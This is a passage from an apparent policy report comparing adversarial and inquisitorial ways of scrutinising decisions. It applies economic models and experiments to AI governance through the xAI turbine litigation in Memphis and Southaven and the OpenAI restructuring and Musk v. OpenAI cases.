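*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the assumptions. Investigators can neither forge nor hide evidence. The decision-maker can see the evidence, but she cannot write a contract that depends on it or on how hard anyone worked, so the investigators' pay can depend only on her decision. That pay cannot be negative, so she cannot fine investigators or charge them for the job.

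Suppose that investigating one side costs 1 unit and produces evidence with probability 0.4, independently of the other side. The decision-maker could hire two advocates, A and B, and pay each only if the decision goes that advocate's way. A wins if she finds evidence and B does not, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A reward of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, therefore just covers her cost on average. The same holds for B, so the decision-maker's total expected payment is 2, which equals the cost of the two investigations.

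Now suppose that one investigator is responsible for both sides and earns a reward whenever the decision departs from the status quo.

| What the investigator does | Chance that the decision changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Investigates one side | 0.40 | 1 |
| Investigates both sides | 0.48 | 2 |

Investigating the second side adds only 0.08 to the neutral examiner's chance of being paid, because evidence on that side may cancel what he has already found. To make the extra unit of work worthwhile, the reward has to be at least 1/0.08, or 12.5. He then receives 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 on average, three times what the advocates cost.

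More generally, if K is the cost of investigating one side and x is the probability of finding evidence there, an advocate needs a reward of K/[x(1 − x)] and the lone investigator needs K/[x(1 − 2x)]. The lone investigator's required reward grows without limit as x approaches 0.5. At 0.5, investigating the second side adds nothing to his chance of being paid, and above 0.5 it lowers that chance, so no reward based on the decision can induce him to investigate both sides. Paying him for the status quo as well does not help, since he could earn that money by doing nothing.

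Advocates are therefore useful in this model even if neither believes in the side it argues, because neither one's task undermines the other's. The advantage depends heavily on the restriction on pay. If the decision-maker could pay 2.5 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do all the work for an expected payment of 2. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, lets pay depend on the information and still finds partisans cheaper than impartial agents.

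The example changes more if the lone investigator can hide evidence. When he finds something on both sides, he can show one piece, hide the other and collect his reward. He is then paid whenever he finds anything, which happens with probability 0.64 if he investigates both sides. A reward of 4.17 is enough to make him investigate both, and his expected pay falls from 6 to about 2.67. But if the decision-maker believes what he shows her, she changes policy wrongly in the 16 per cent of cases where he found evidence for both sides.

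In the basic model, the two advocates have nothing to hide, because each looks only for evidence that helps her own side. Real investigations can also turn up evidence that hurts the side conducting them. A company that tests a drug to show that it works may discover a side effect, and its opponent will learn of this only by finding the same effect or getting the company's records.

Timing also causes problems when the search has two stages, a case Beniers and colleagues consider. If A's advocate finds evidence early, B's advocate can no longer win outright and will stop looking unless she earns something for restoring the status quo. But a reward for the status quo also goes to advocates who do nothing. Having the advocates take turns allows smaller rewards, because the second one's reward can depend on what the first one found. With the numbers above, the second advocate would need only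 2.5 for cancelling A's evidence, or for winning if A had none. European governments often prepare budgets this way, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. But taking turns either lengthens the process or leaves each side less time to search.

Other models are more favourable to the neutral examiner. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that opposing parties know more than an examiner but present only their most favourable evidence. If seven tests of a safeguard found failure rates of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 per cent, an examiner who averaged them all would get 5 per cent. A court that took the midpoint of the parties' most favourable results, 1 and 20 per cent, would get 10.5 per cent. But the parties may also know of tests that the examiner would miss, and Kobayashi and Froeb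 find that neither procedure is always better.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin favours relying on the parties for evidence even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. The arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the side more likely to have the evidence, and rule against that side if it produces none.

### What happened in experiments

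The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker began the best-known experiments in the early 1970s. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), written with Allan Lind, they asked people to judge a fictional assault in which the defendant claimed self-defence. They first led some of them to expect guilt by showing them similar cases where the defendant had clearly acted unlawfully. The participants then received the same evidence from either one neutral presenter or two opposing ones. Their expectations influenced their judgments less when the presenters opposed each other.

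In the group's 1973 experiment on finding evidence, law students played attorneys who could buy facts about a case, and the experimenters varied how many of the available facts favoured each party. Students who represented a party bought more facts than neutral investigators did when the early ones went against their client, which fits the idea that advocates keep looking when a neutral investigator would stop. But the weaker side's extra effort also made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was. The same effect could help a company with a bad safety record.

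In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues tested how well each procedure revealed hidden facts. In their mock disputes, one party knew a fact that would damage its own case. The parties ran the questioning under the adversarial procedure, and the judge ran it under the inquisitorial one. The judge's questioning revealed the fact more often when only that party knew about it, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had some clue to it. Opponents have a strong motive to ask damaging questions, but they have to know roughly what to ask about.

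Eva Hoppe and David Kusterer tested the incentive problem from *Advocates* directly in *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011), though with salespeople instead of investigators. Their laboratory experiment involved 474 students in Cologne, some of whom acted as employers and set the others' pay. Promoting one product raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points. In the version with a conflict, it also lowered the other product's chance by 30 percentage points.

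| Both products promoted | One salesperson | Two salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Sales conflict | 36.7% | 75% |
| No conflict | 87.7% | 70% |

The conflict discouraged a single salesperson much as the theory predicts, but employers with two salespeople earned no more, averaging €7.20 against €7.50 with one. *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) explains that employers paid two people more in total, and that some single salespeople responded to a generous offer by doing both jobs anyway. A conscientious neutral examiner might likewise do both jobs, a possibility that the model of self-interested investigators leaves out.

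These experiments used simple, ready-made facts, and none required a judge to understand difficult science. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reports that experimental subjects invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whatever system their own country uses. That preference may help the losers accept a decision, but it is not evidence that the decision is correct. Thibaut and Walker, the leading experimenters on adversarial procedure, drew this distinction in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978). They recommended giving the parties control where interests conflict, but they thought a disinterested third party should control the inquiry when the aim is to find the truth. Kantrowitz's court was for disputes of the second kind, so they would have given its judges a larger role in the investigation.

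### When one side owns the model

A frontier AI developer controls its model, the records of how it trained and tested the model, and much of the computing power needed to repeat the tests. This situation meets few of the conditions that favour opposed advocates.

The example from *Advocates* assumes that both sides find evidence equally easily. Suppose the developer still has a 0.4 chance of finding evidence for each unit it spends, but a critic who can only use the public version of the model has a 0.05 chance. The critic would still look if the prize were large enough, about 33 units, and the expected payment would still be 1. But the critic would spend 20 units for each piece of evidence found, compared with 2.5 for the developer. Giving the critic the developer's access would produce eight times as much evidence for the same money.

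The assumption that nobody can hide evidence is even less realistic. A developer that tests a model to show that it is safe may find that it isn't, and may be the only party that knows. This resembles the version of Block's experiment in which the judge did better than the opponent. It is therefore probably better to start with a public examiner who has the power to demand records and question staff. Once some of the records have been disclosed, opposing experts have the clues they need, much as the leaked doubts of government engineers helped the intervenors in the core cooling hearings. When developers now arrange reviews of their own safety claims, they usually decide how much the reviewer sees.

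An examiner could also treat a developer's silence as evidence, as Milgrom and Roberts suggest, if she had a list of the tests the developer should have run. Shin's argument also supports making the developer prove its safety claims. Neither method works for a danger that nobody outside the company has thought of. Rival developers would be well qualified to suggest what is missing, and they have a commercial motive to expose each other's failures unless they all rely on the same weak safeguard.

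The two sides may also differ in wealth or in what they stand to gain, which affects how much each investigates. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost. But each side's wealth limits what it can investigate, so they conclude that state-controlled investigation may be better. A chapter of Kusterer's thesis, written with Florian Gössl and Achim Wambach, considers a company that wants to merge with a competitor and a regulator that opposes the merger. The company has more to gain from winning, so it investigates all three issues in the case, while the regulator may give up and investigate none.

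Their remedy is to let the judge hear only two of the issues, which can bring the regulator back into the contest. The judge loses all information about the third issue but gets evidence from both sides on the other two. In their model, limiting the hearing reduces the expected harm from wrong decisions if each possible piece of evidence exists with a probability between about 27 and 73 per cent. A hearing on a frontier model might also work better if it examined one or two dangers properly instead of covering everything in the developer's safety report. But their model treats all three issues as equally important, and a developer would try to exclude the one on which its evidence was weakest.

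## The challenges to xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Outsiders can photograph a frontier developer's power plant, though they can seldom examine its model. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and of Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, have spent two years challenging the gas turbines that supply electricity to data centres belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The data centres run xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI.

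All the challenges concern xAI's infrastructure, not the safety of Grok. They are still useful evidence about contestation because residents have used most of the channels American law gives them, including complaints, public hearings, permit appeals and a citizen suit.

### Memphis

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's first data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024, and turbines soon appeared on the site. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the residents' groups, asked the Shelby County Health Department for the turbines' permits. The department had none, according to the Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) against xAI that sixteen turbines were powering the data centre by August 2024.

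In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. In April the law centre obtained aerial photographs showing 35. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running. Hundreds of people came to a public meeting on 25 April, and everyone who commented opposed the permit.

The NAACP notified xAI on 17 June that it intended to sue. The company replied that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws (Semafor, *NAACP plans to sue Musk’s AI company over Memphis facility pollution*, 2025). It then removed the turbines that had no permit. Their removal may have been the residents' main success in Memphis, although xAI might have removed them anyway, since the health department granted it a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. The permit limits the plant to 87 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog and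 can aggravate asthma.

On 16 July the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, an environmental justice group, appealed to the county's air pollution control board. They argued that xAI had run the temporary turbines illegally and that the permit for the permanent ones should therefore wait. At a seven-hour hearing on 15 December, xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", the Tri-State Defender reported. The health department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that such turbines needed no permit. The board voted 6 to 1 to dismiss the appeal as moot.

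A dispute is moot when a ruling can no longer change anything for the parties, usually because the disputed conduct has stopped. The temporary turbines were gone, so the board ended the appeal without deciding whether xAI had needed a permit for them. Federal courts are more reluctant to dismiss a case as moot when the defendant has stopped voluntarily. In Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw (2000), which arose from the South Carolina mercury discharges, the Supreme Court held that such a defendant must show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to recur. xAI would have found that difficult, because it was already running temporary turbines in Southaven, less than ten miles away. But the county board had no power over Mississippi, so a ruling against xAI would not have stopped those turbines.

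The mayors of Memphis and Shelby County appoint the board's members, and one of those mayors had publicly played down the number of turbines. That is a reason to question the board's independence, though it doesn't show that the six members were wrong about mootness. On 9 January 2026, less than four weeks after the hearing, the EPA addressed the underlying question in a revised rule, which according to the law centre stated that even portable turbines require permits.

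### Southaven

On the day the two groups appealed in Memphis, xAI's affiliate MZX Tech bought the site of a former power station in Southaven. xAI had announced a second data centre nearby, Colossus 2, four months earlier, so the purchase was not necessarily an attempt to escape the appeal. Large data centres can also wait a long time for a grid connection, and Lawfare describes xAI as one of several developers that chose to supply their own power.

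On 25 July 2025 an xAI executive told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that the company planned to run turbines in the state and believed it could do so without permits. MDEQ agreed four days later, on the understanding that each turbine would stay on a flatbed trailer and leave within 12 months. Residents learned about the turbines only in November, when neighbours began to complain about the noise.

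The number of temporary turbines kept growing. The NAACP's complaint gives the counts up to January 2026. Later counts come from the NAACP's request for an injunction, Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and Mississippi Today.

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven | Basis |
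|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Emails from the company's consultants to MDEQ |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| 3 January 2026 | 27 | Aerial photographs |
| May 2026 | 33 | NAACP |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 59 | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | 69 | Mississippi Today |

In January 2026 xAI applied for a permit for a separate, permanent plant of 41 turbines. Hundreds of residents attended MDEQ's hearing on 17 February, and in three hours nobody spoke in favour. MDEQ approved the permit on 10 March. The NAACP cites emails between EPA and MDEQ staff about a "rush to get this permit finalized". The hearing probably had little influence on the outcome, but unanimous opposition at a hearing isn't a legal ground for refusing a permit.

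The permit limits the permanent plant to 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for a capacity of 1,200 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 temporary turbines, with a capacity of 495 megawatts, could emit about 1,700 tons a year, which is nearly ten times as much per megawatt. A fast approval could therefore have been good for the neighbours if the permanent turbines had promptly replaced the temporary ones. But the permanent turbines are late, and MDEQ has let xAI run some of the temporary ones for another five months.

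On 9 April the NAACP, Young, Gifted & Green and the Safe and Sound Coalition appealed against the permit for the 41 turbines. They argue that MDEQ relied on faulty data that understated the pollution from the plant and its neighbours. Nobody seems to have reported a decision on the appeal by early December.

MDEQ has been tougher on xAI over water than over its turbines. In July 2026, its inspectors confirmed that MZX Tech had begun building on about 30 acres without the required stormwater permits. Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* reports that the maximum penalty is $25,000 a day and that the company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million. The agency is evidently willing to punish the company for some breaches, so its position on the turbines may reflect a sincere reading of the law and not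 just a wish to help xAI.

Residents also filed a proposed class action over noise, claiming that the plant has reduced their home values and quality of life (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). Unlike a citizen suit, this kind of claim can lead to compensation for the neighbours themselves.

### The citizen suit and the "mobile source" argument

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act on 14 April 2026, 60 days after giving notice. The first of their three claims is that xAI built and ran the temporary plant without the permits that Mississippi's federally approved air plan requires.

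They also claim that xAI needed a further permit, which would have required the best available pollution controls, because the plant could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Finally, they claim that xAI broke the rules for plants that could emit more than 10 tons a year of a hazardous pollutant. They estimate that the first 27 turbines could emit 19 tons a year of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. These figures are for potential emissions, not measured ones.

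xAI's main defence is that the turbines are "mobile sources", which Mississippi's plan exempts from permits. The exemption is meant for things like cars and trains, the NAACP replies, and federal rules treat a turbine as stationary if it does not move under its own power while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. Many companies have an interest in the answer. If xAI's argument succeeded, a wide range of similar power plants might no longer need permits, according to Arnold & Porter's *Fast Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026).

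Judge Debra Brown rejected the defence on 30 October and held that the NAACP had a right to sue under the act. She reasoned that the turbines were too large to fit the exemption and did not propel themselves while running. MDEQ's letter supported xAI's position, but Brown ruled that she did not have to follow the agency's interpretation.

No court has found that xAI broke the law. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the facts alleged by the plaintiffs are true and considers whether those facts would give them a case. Brown has therefore decided what "mobile source" means, subject to appeal, but the NAACP must still prove its facts. The ruling is still a serious setback for xAI, which has relied on the exemption rather than claiming to have permits for the temporary turbines.

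The ruling changed nothing at the site. MDEQ's spokesperson said on 4 November that the agency was not a party to the case or bound by the order, and that it would align its policies with the law once the litigation ended.

### Whether the government can end a citizen suit

On 15 June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. According to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the department had never joined a citizen suit against a private company to argue that the court must dismiss the case. The department said shutting off the turbines would threaten national security. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military uses a version of Grok for targeting and intelligence. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also supported dismissal.

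The department's legal argument went beyond national security. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the department argued that this includes deciding when not to enforce a law, so no private group could overrule the government's choice to leave a polluter alone. The department also pointed out that permitting was Mississippi's job and that the state had decided xAI needed no permit, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports.

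This argument has some merit. Voters can, at least in principle, hold a president responsible for enforcement, but they have no such control over the NAACP. A private group also has no duty to weigh the harm to the military or the electricity supply before asking a judge to close a plant. But Congress weighed those interests when it wrote the Clean Air Act. Regulators can already block most citizen suits under the act by diligently prosecuting the violation themselves. The president can also exempt a plant from the act's hazardous-pollutant standards for up to two years on national security grounds if the technology to comply is not available, but the department wanted a power without any such conditions.

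The Justice Department's motion relied partly on United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a whistleblower's fraud suit over the whistleblower's objection. The NAACP answered that the fraud statute has materially different wording, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026) explains. The fraud statute expressly allows the government to dismiss a suit, and the whistleblower is trying to recover money that the government lost. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA's administrator intervene but does not mention dismissal.

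In July the department added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, to its motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes his earlier omission as an apparent mistake. With xAI's support, the department also asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to pause the case. The court refused because Brown had not yet ruled.

On 19 October Brown let the government join the suit but not end it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the act that would let the government end the suit, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the act. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that she did not consider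 the national security concerns relevant.

Four days later the government filed its own complaint against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection. In the complaint, the government cited a statement that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

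xAI had made its own constitutional argument, that citizen suits unlawfully hand executive power to private groups. Brown rejected this in her 30 October ruling. In a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, she reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name and "seek penalties that redress harm to themselves". This may look odd, since any penalty goes to the US Treasury. The Supreme Court explained the connection in the Laidlaw case, where it held that a penalty can help a polluter's neighbours by deterring further pollution.

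Higher courts could still disagree. Three justices suggested in *Polansky* that private suits on the government's behalf may violate Article II, and *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* (King, 2026) reports that some justices might be receptive to the Justice Department's theory. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal immediately (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). It needs permission because a party that fails to get a case dismissed must normally wait until the case ends to appeal.

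A government victory would have consequences far beyond Mississippi. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism relies on an outside group to act when a regulator tolerates evasion, and the group could not do so if that same regulator could cancel its suit.

### What a penalty or an injunction would do

The Clean Air Act allows a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. The maximum for a full year is about $45 million, or 0.2 per cent of the $20 billion that xAI has announced for Southaven. The NAACP asks for the maximum "per day per violation", and the parties could dispute what counts as one violation.

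| Violations counted each day | Maximum penalty for a year | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 million | 0.2% |
| 3 (one for each claim) | $136 million | 0.7% |
| 27 (one for each turbine in the complaint) | $1.2 billion | 6% |

No court has decided how to count the violations in this case, and the NAACP's complaint does not spell out a count for each turbine.

A company deciding whether to wait for a permit would compare the penalty with the cost of waiting. If $20 billion of equipment stood idle and financing it cost 10 per cent a year, each day of waiting would cost about $5.5 million, or 44 times the maximum daily penalty for one violation. The maximum for 27 violations would be $3.4 million a day, so the company would save money by breaking the law and paying the full penalty. This example overstates the incentive, because xAI has not yet spent all of the $20 billion and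 could have run fewer turbines with better controls.

Besides the maximum penalty, judges must consider a company's good faith, which helps xAI because its regulator told it in writing that it needed no permit. They must also consider how much the company gained by not complying, which could raise the penalty.

An order to stop the turbines would be a much bigger threat. xAI argued in June that an abrupt loss of power would largely stop Grok from working, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). The NAACP requested a preliminary injunction on 6 May, and the court scheduled a hearing for 24 August. Brown had still not ruled on the request when she refused to dismiss the case on 30 October.

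Judge Brown's rejection of the "mobile source" argument makes it easier for the NAACP to show that it will probably win. The NAACP must also show that irreparable harm is likely, and actual pollution readings would be better evidence of that than estimates of what the turbines could emit. National security may come up again at this stage, because a court has to consider the public interest before granting an injunction. In Winter, the case that set the current test, the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training, although environmental groups said the sonar harmed whales. Brown could also order something short of a shutdown, such as better pollution controls or a limit on how many turbines run at once.

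The delay has favoured xAI. The company had 27 temporary turbines in Southaven when the NAACP sued, and six months later it had 69. It says it will remove all 69 by July 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. If the courts have not ruled on an injunction by then, the request for one could become moot, much as the Memphis appeal did. The claim for penalties would probably survive, because the Supreme Court held in *Laidlaw* that such a claim does not automatically become moot when a polluter starts to comply. The penalties are small compared with xAI's investment, but the claim for them may keep the case alive long enough for a court to decide whether the company broke the law.

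### Why residents can challenge turbines but not models

One of the NAACP's members is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines. She breathes their exhaust, worries about asthma and wears earplugs to sleep. If her account is true, these harms should be enough for standing to sue. Someone who fears that a future version of Grok could help a terrorist make a weapon can't show a judge a comparable injury.

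A court hearing her case also has a permit requirement to enforce, whereas a developer needs no federal permit to release a model. Evidence about turbines is also easier to get than evidence about skipped safety tests. The residents' lawyers proved how many turbines were on the Memphis site by having someone fly over it with a camera, but outsiders can't use a camera to find out whether a developer skipped a test.

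A judge in a pollution suit can only enforce pollution law, so people who worry about AI models can't rely on these suits as a substitute for oversight of the models themselves. Losing its electricity would stop a developer from training, but a developer with a dangerous model would still win the suit if its power plant were fully permitted.

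## OpenAI before California's courts and attorney general

California's charity law, consumer law and frontier AI statute, unlike pollution law, apply to some of what OpenAI has promised about its models. Since 2024, opponents have tried to hold the company to its charitable purpose, its published safety rules and its assurances about how it tests models. Much of this effort has depended on California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, who was sometimes the only person the law allowed to act.

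### How two attorneys general negotiated the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it proposed to end that control and turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, a separate nonprofit would fund good causes but have no explicit connection to AI safety.

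The people a charity serves usually can't sue to enforce its purpose. In Delaware the attorney general represents them, and in OpenAI's case they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to analyse the recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also reviewed it because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets in California.

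Everyone else could only write to them. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop the conversion. In April 2025 more than 50 organisations petitioned him to halt it until OpenAI's charitable funds were back in nonprofit hands. They valued those funds at up to $300 billion (San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*), roughly the value of the whole company at the time. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) replied that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Bonta did not have to give the petitioners a hearing or a decision, and they had no right to see OpenAI's financial records or to appeal.

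Objecting to the restructuring could also lead to legal costs. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. That was a legitimate question in the lawsuit, but a small organisation has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide.

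In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Jennings credits pressure from herself and Bonta. The petition may also have helped, though nobody can separate the two effects. In September, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, both attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, as MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025) reports. They had unusual leverage because SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, could cut its funding of the company by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year. Delay therefore helped the reviewers, although it usually helps a developer whose conduct is in dispute.

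Both attorneys general cleared the restructuring in late October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot be a director.

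These terms are better for the public than those OpenAI first proposed, but they are hard for the public to enforce. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must give the attorney general's office 21 days' notice before a change of control or of the company's mission, but not before it releases a model. Senior executives are available to meet the office privately every quarter. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, but the only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, who can end the agreement by mutual consent.

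In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of the terms and could confirm that OpenAI was complying with only five. It presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because it knew of no breach. Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, although the agreement required a second by late October. The review also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help it oversee the company. The reviewers oppose the deal but credit OpenAI where they can verify compliance. Their uncertainty about the rest is a fair criticism, because the public cannot tell whether OpenAI is complying, even if Bonta can.

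### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, donated about $38 million to it and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a federal court in California, and later added Microsoft, a major investor, as a defendant. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit he funded into a business. He sought up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The damages would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, but Musk also owned xAI, a competitor that stood to gain if a court held OpenAI back.

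Musk failed to win the state's support for his lawsuit against OpenAI. He had named Attorney General Bonta as a party, and Bonta asked to be dismissed from the case (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). In April 2025, Bonta's office also refused Musk's request to sue on the public's behalf (MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025)). The office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Musk's lawyers considered asking a state court to review the refusal (MLex's *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (2025)).

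Musk therefore needed standing of his own. OpenAI argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had also given much of his money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own whatever a donor pays in. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026 (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). She relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 case in which California's Supreme Court let some of a charity's trustees sue, partly because an attorney general cannot realistically police every charity alone. Later California decisions extended this to donors who give for a specific purpose. She held that Musk did not lose standing by using donor-advised funds, because the sponsors had passed on his money as he advised.

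The court in *Holt* had also wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, so a ruling that helped Musk did not help the 50 petitioners. Encode could only file an amicus brief, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. This is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case and cannot call witnesses or appeal. Delaware's attorney general also filed one.

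In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against the conversion, calling it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* quotes her as adding that if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaking it, the balance of harms would favour Musk. Under Posner's formula, a plaintiff with an even chance of success gets the injunction if he would suffer the greater harm, so Musk might have won by that test if the rest of his case was strong. But Gonzalez Rogers required him to show that he would probably succeed. The restructuring had been complete for six months when the trial opened in late April 2026.

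After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took about two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed the claims (Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026), and no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

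Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment. The first claim was late if he knew, or should have known, of the harm before August 2021, and the second if he knew, or should have known, before August 2022. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. But Altman had sent him the planned terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in 2020 Musk himself wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

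The verdict is reasonable on that evidence, but it leaves anyone who objects to a gradual change in an awkward position. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a nonprofit that still controlled its subsidiary and capped investors' returns, so a judge might have found no breach yet. By the time the change was unmistakable, the deadline for suing had passed. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* takes the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so Bonta could probably have brought Musk's central claim in time.

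The lawsuit made a great deal of evidence public. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because saying so would be a lie if OpenAI changed form three months later. In 2018, a Microsoft executive wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Former directors explained why they dismissed Altman in 2023.

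Some of the testimony concerned how well the attorneys general's deal was working. Kolter said his committee had formally asked to delay two model releases and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. During the trial, the petitioners' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), used the new evidence to ask Bonta to revisit the deal. The coalition had an argument, because Bonta's agreement not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and leaving out nothing material, but it could not make him reply.

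Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle. Appeals courts seldom overturn a finding about what somebody knew and when. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) describes an appeal that was under way by July in a separate trade-secrets case brought by xAI. Nobody seems to have reported any further step in the charity case.

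### The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53

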